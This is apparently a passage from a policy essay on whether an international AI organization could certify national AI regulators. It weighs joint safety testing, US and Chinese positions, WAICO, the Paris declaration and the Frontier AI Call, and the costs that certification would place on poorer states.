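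The European Union has the opposite problem, with strong legal powers but a small staff. China's regulator also has real powers, since companies must register many public AI services and pass a security assessment before launch. But these rules don't cover a model that a company never offers to the Chinese public, even a dangerous one used only in its own laboratory. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents the country in talks with foreign institutes, is a network of research organizations, not a regulator. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on an online forum, warns that Chinese regulators can lack the independence and incentives to enforce even national law consistently.

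All of these systems rely heavily on what companies tell them. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical way to verify the amount of computation a company reports. A strict IAIO would probably refuse all four a certificate at first. If it lowered its standards to admit them, the firewall would protect companies' secrets without giving other countries much assurance.

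### What joint testing has shown

Ten governments' testing bodies already work together in a network founded in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the AI Security Institute (2026). China is not a member.

The network has run three joint exercises. In the first, members used two software platforms and compared how differences in method affected the results (International Network of AI Safety Institutes). The second examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third concerned AI agents. The AI Security Institute lists nine participants in it, not including the United States.

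These exercises show that national bodies can agree on methods and work through technical problems together. This helps prepare for mutual recognition, because two laboratories that run the same test differently may disagree about whether a model is safe. But the exercises were meant to improve testing methods, so they didn't show whether a government would let foreign testers examine its leading company's unreleased model, or stop the release if the testers found a danger.

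The IAIO could build on this cooperation by having a second member's institute repeat a random sample of each regulator's tests. The two institutes could work at the developer's site, so the model never left the country, and report only the results to the IAIO. Members would have to guarantee this access in law, since the British institute lost its access after a mere request. International staff could count chips and check their locations, which reveals much less than testing does about how a company builds its models.

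Nuclear inspection in China offers a precedent for combining national and international staff. *Local detours on a narrow path* describes IAEA inspectors working alongside two national agencies that are not politically independent. The IAEA can accept the agencies' lack of independence because its inspectors take their own measurements. The IAIO would need to be able to do the same for chips before it could rely on a regulator whose independence it doubted.

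## Would the United States, China and other states take part?

International staff could count chips in California or Shenzhen only if the American and Chinese governments let them in. Certification requires less of governments, but each would still have to let a foreign body judge its regulator. Each government's decision probably depends on how many of a certificate's benefits it can get without one.

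### The United States

American companies sell AI in most of the world, so the United States could gain a lot from a certificate that opens many markets at once. Foreign competitors would have to follow the same minimum rules. An American regulator would keep American companies' secrets, and the voting rules Trager and colleagues suggest would guarantee the United States a seat on the IAIO's board.

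In return, Congress would have to give some agency the power to stop a dangerous training run, a power the American testing centre lacks. Foreign auditors could then find that agency inadequate. Under the strong version of the scheme, the United States would also have to close its market to friendly countries without a certificate.

These burdens are worth accepting only if other countries would otherwise shut out American models. Hardly any would now, so the United States already has most of what a certificate would bring it.

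At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, US President Trump said he opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

The United States and China do negotiate directly. In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports. In Shenzhen, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). A day later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use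 AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). As reported, these agreements provide principles and a means of communication but give neither side a way to verify the other's compliance.

The administration therefore seems to object to an outside rule-maker more than to commitments in general. That would make certification easier for Washington to accept than an inspection treaty, since American law would still govern American companies. But the IAIO could still decide that the United States had failed certification, and a president who rejects global regulation is very unlikely to accept that, though a later president might.

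Trager expects companies to push their governments towards common rules, but the evidence for this in the United States is mixed. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an international declaration in Paris in November. Google and Meta did not (Nichols, 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). The declaration has no penalties, so the companies that signed it risked little.

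### China

Unlike export controls, certification would set conditions that China could meet. China's rules for public AI services would be a start toward meeting them. A certificate could reopen markets to hosted Chinese models such as DeepSeek's.

However, auditors would also ask about the regulator's independence and about models that companies keep in their laboratories. Chinese officials would have to answer these questions from an organization that American allies had probably founded. A certificate alone would not get China the advanced chips it most wants.

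China has built its own organization instead. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). The organization is independent of the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026), although the UN secretary-general attended the ceremony.

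By November WAICO had 38 founding members. China was the first to complete its approval of the agreement, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). WAICO is more than a proposal, but it is not yet fully operating.

A council of members will make WAICO's decisions and a secretariat will carry them out, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. WAICO's priorities are to build AI skills in developing countries, match countries that need AI with suppliers, and support the UN's work. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from RCC, a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities,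 also lists harmonizing technical standards. Neither account describes inspections, certificates or penalties.

WAICO also grew out of a 2023 Chinese initiative that emphasized respect for national sovereignty. That principle would be hard to reconcile with a public finding that a member's regulator is incompetent. For now, WAICO competes with an IAIO for members but does not offer a rival certificate. That could change if its technical standards became a condition for Chinese technology or finance. SESEC considers it an open question whether members will adopt Chinese-led standards.

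In Shenzhen, Xi urged the United States and China to tackle AI's security risks together and keep the technology under human control. He was asking for cooperation between equals, so China would probably join a certification scheme only if it helped write the standards and the United States accepted the same audits.

### Other states with AI industries or large markets

The European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, India and others buy much of their most advanced AI from companies they cannot supervise during training. Each can do little alone to change how the United States or China oversees developers, but certification would let them set conditions together.

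If the United States stayed out, other states that joined would have to ban the American models their own businesses rely on, and Washington could retaliate. So far, these states have signed declarations that contain no trade restrictions.

The most ambitious of these is the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models of September 2026. Its first signatories were leaders or ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Eleven of the countries are European: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

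The signatories ask companies to accept mandatory tests before release and to give independent evaluators enough access. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

The Call is the closest that a group of governments has come to requesting something like the IAIO, but the two still differ greatly. The Call does not specify whether anyone would verify the conduct of companies, data centres or governments. The institution could call a meeting about a dangerous model, but the text provides no penalty for the state that allowed it. On 22 September, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed the absent powers as the United States, China, the United Kingdom,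 France, Japan and India. The Call remains open to them.

France, Japan and the United Kingdom did sign the Paris declaration of 9 November, as did Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists these nine governments and nine companies. The United States and China again did not join.

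The Paris signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards. They will publish evaluation findings in a standard format, leaving out sensitive material. Developers promise to disclose known risks and to be able to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use. Governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers.

The declaration also requires compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". Each government may therefore decide whether its own authority is competent, which is the judgement that the IAIO would make. The declaration creates no body to make that judgement and sets no penalties.

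Official versions of the Paris Call at first differed in their commitment to verification. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the matters that need immediate results, as does the Dutch text. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on the day of signing with only six governments, omits the word from the same sentence. Canada's page may reproduce an earlier draft. Either way, governments were still settling the text at the last moment, and including the word does not amount to a promise to admit inspectors.

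The United Kingdom wants a broader agreement. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced on 30 November that it would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Earlier that month, the United Kingdom and Norway issued a joint statement that covers international AI governance (UK Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

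The G20 includes both the United States and China, so the Compact would cover more of the AI powers than any of the other plans, but a text acceptable to every member would probably be vague. Burnham also has no British AI statute to offer as a model. *Business Quarter* reported in December that he wanted international principles to come before a dedicated bill.

Some of these governments are closer to setting conditions on their own. EconoTimes reports that Australia plans six safety duties for frontier AI companies that want to operate there, and a new regulator that could impose significant penalties. The government has not set a date for the legislation. The law would penalize companies rather than countries, but it would give Australia rules it could contribute to a certification scheme.

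These states also avoid choosing a side. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both the Call and November's American-led supply-chain accord. They might well back an IAIO if the United States tolerated it, but hesitate if the United States opposed it.

### States with small markets and little AI industry

Certification would offer most governments help in writing rules and some protection from careless developers abroad. It would also require scarce officials and money. If they stayed out, they could lose access to the foreign models their citizens use.

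These governments have mostly gone to forums open to everyone. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, with 170 countries present. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), co-written by Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, describes some agreement on how to begin. The UN's scientific panel on AI presented its first assessment at the Dialogue but still has no formal channel into the negotiations, which continue next May.

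Finlay and Bogantes Zamora, who led the discussions on safety, recommend that the UN develop a shared safety baseline from existing texts. They also suggest that a few countries jointly test how different regulatory systems can work on an equal footing. The dialogue itself has not produced an auditable standard and has no power to inspect or penalize.

WAICO attracted many of the same governments. SESEC listed 37 members in August, including 13 in Africa, and cited a Chinese estimate that the 37 together account for nearly half of the world's population and territory. Most of the members have limited technical capabilities.

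### Would the rules shut poorer countries out?

Critics can fairly object that leading states would write the IAIO's rules after building their own AI industries without such rules. A poor country with no developer and no large data centre would have almost nothing to license, so a sensible auditor could pass it easily, but the rules would become a burden when it tried to build an AI industry.

The chips for the smallest data centre that needs a licence under the 2023 proposal would cost about $31 million at the 2025 chip price that Scher and colleagues use. A national research project could afford that. But the country would also need a regulator that could supervise the centre, and certified states would refuse to sell the chips until the IAIO approved that regulator.

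Experience in finance adds to this worry. Haiti and Cameroon have been on the anti-money-laundering grey list for years, while the United States has never been on it despite its own failings.

Trager and colleagues give three answers. The first is the monitoring service, which would largely solve the shortage of engineers. Unless richer members paid for it, it would add to the cost of joining. Some governments would also dislike having foreign staff supervise their only data centre.

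Assistance could help a country build its own agency, as foreign trainers did for Kyrgyzstan's aviation regulator. But this takes years, and the country would fall further behind while it waited for its certificate.

Board seats would address the objection more directly by letting poorer states vote on thresholds and deadlines. But if votes depended on national income, these states could be outvoted on every important decision. Attending meetings also costs money. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora call for a dedicated trust fund, like the one that supports the UN's climate panel, to help governments with less money take part in UN talks. The IAIO would need a similar fund.

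Together, the three answers make it possible for a poor country to comply but give it little reason to do so. A minister in Senegal or Zambia, both WAICO members, could reasonably prefer an organization that promises training and technology to one that would audit the country. The ozone treaty had the same difficulty until its members created a fund to cover the costs.

An IAIO should offer both. It should also guarantee certified states a modest supply of chips, because otherwise a country could pay for a regulator, pass the audit and still get nothing. Members should keep selling ordinary AI services to states without frontier developers, because cutting those states off would hurt their citizens and do almost nothing to prevent a dangerous training run.

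### Do national rules agree well enough to certify?

The international texts differ more in their powers than in their subjects.

| Initiative | Standards | Verification | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | Participants propose a baseline | None | None |
| WAICO | It aims to harmonize technical standards | None announced | None announced |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | A possible new institution would set them | The institution would "enable" it | None |
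| Paris declaration | Signatories promise a common framework | An aim, with some independent evaluation | None |
| Manchester Compact (planned) | Broad principles | Independent checks | None announced |

Tests before release, independent evaluators and incident reports appear repeatedly. The August 2026 study of twenty middle-power jurisdictions found that national rules also cover similar subjects.

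Rules with similar wording can give governments very different powers. The EU, the United Kingdom and California all have arrangements for learning about a frontier model's risks, but of the three only the EU can demand access to the model. An auditor who checked only whether each had a rule on risk assessment would pass all three.

Incident reporting has the same problem on a smaller scale. California and New York set different deadlines, and the Paris signatories have not yet agreed on how to classify incidents. The IAIO could solve this fairly easily by setting a common definition and deadline. It could then check whether each regulator receives reports in time and passes them on.

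Regulators' powers are much harder to compare, especially where each agency supervises only one sector. The auditor then has to find out whether any agency could stop a company that trains a general-purpose model.

The November comparison *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* shows that outsiders can at least grade countries on the same criteria. Its questions about foreign AI providers would also help with mutual recognition, because a government needs to know how a partner treats foreign models before relying on that partner's tests. However, counting decisions is easier than judging whether they were right.

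AI rules have probably converged enough for a first certificate on incident reporting and published safety plans, but they still differ too much for one based on licences or a power to halt training. The narrower certificate would be worth having, but it would hardly justify a trade ban, because a state could earn it without having the power to stop any AI project.

### A club that grows or a universal start

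A universal organization could begin with the UN dialogue. Poorer states would be present when governments wrote the first draft, and no one could call the result an American or Chinese project. But the United States opposes global rules, so a text that every state accepted in the next few years would almost certainly contain no penalties. The UN could more usefully develop the shared baseline and let a smaller group of states decide what consequences to attach to it.

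The declarations suggest who might be in that group. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both the Call and the Paris declaration. Together the two texts have 24 national signatories, plus the European Commission. These governments have shown an interest in common standards, but none has agreed to exclude anyone.

Without the United States and China, which produce most of the leading models and have most of the computing power, such a club would have very little to withhold. Dutch and Japanese companies make essential chipmaking machines, but withholding these machines to make the United States accept an audit would disrupt the chip supply that the club's own members depend on.

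The club's main asset would be its customers, who matter to American companies. Several of these companies accepted the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models. However, if the United States refused to join, members would have to be willing to give up the best models, and there is no sign that they are. In the invented five-market example, C, D and E could not sustain an agreement without A and B.

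A club of this kind should therefore begin with an incentive that is weaker than a ban but that its members could maintain. They could audit one another's regulators and give faster approval to models from countries that passed.

If the United States joined, most of the world's AI computing power would come under certified regulators, and members could credibly threaten to exclude other countries. China, if it stayed out, would lose some foreign customers but could still train models at home. If China joined without the United States, members would get better information about Chinese developers but still could not influence the largest group of frontier companies, which is in the United States. American membership would matter more for enforcement, but certification would do little about the race between the two countries unless both joined.

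Founders should invite both the United States and China from the start and accept members of rival organizations. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa have joined WAICO and also signed the Call, so at least some governments see no conflict between the two. If the club made governments choose, it would lose members in the regions where it has fewest and strengthen China's suspicion that certification was another way to contain it.
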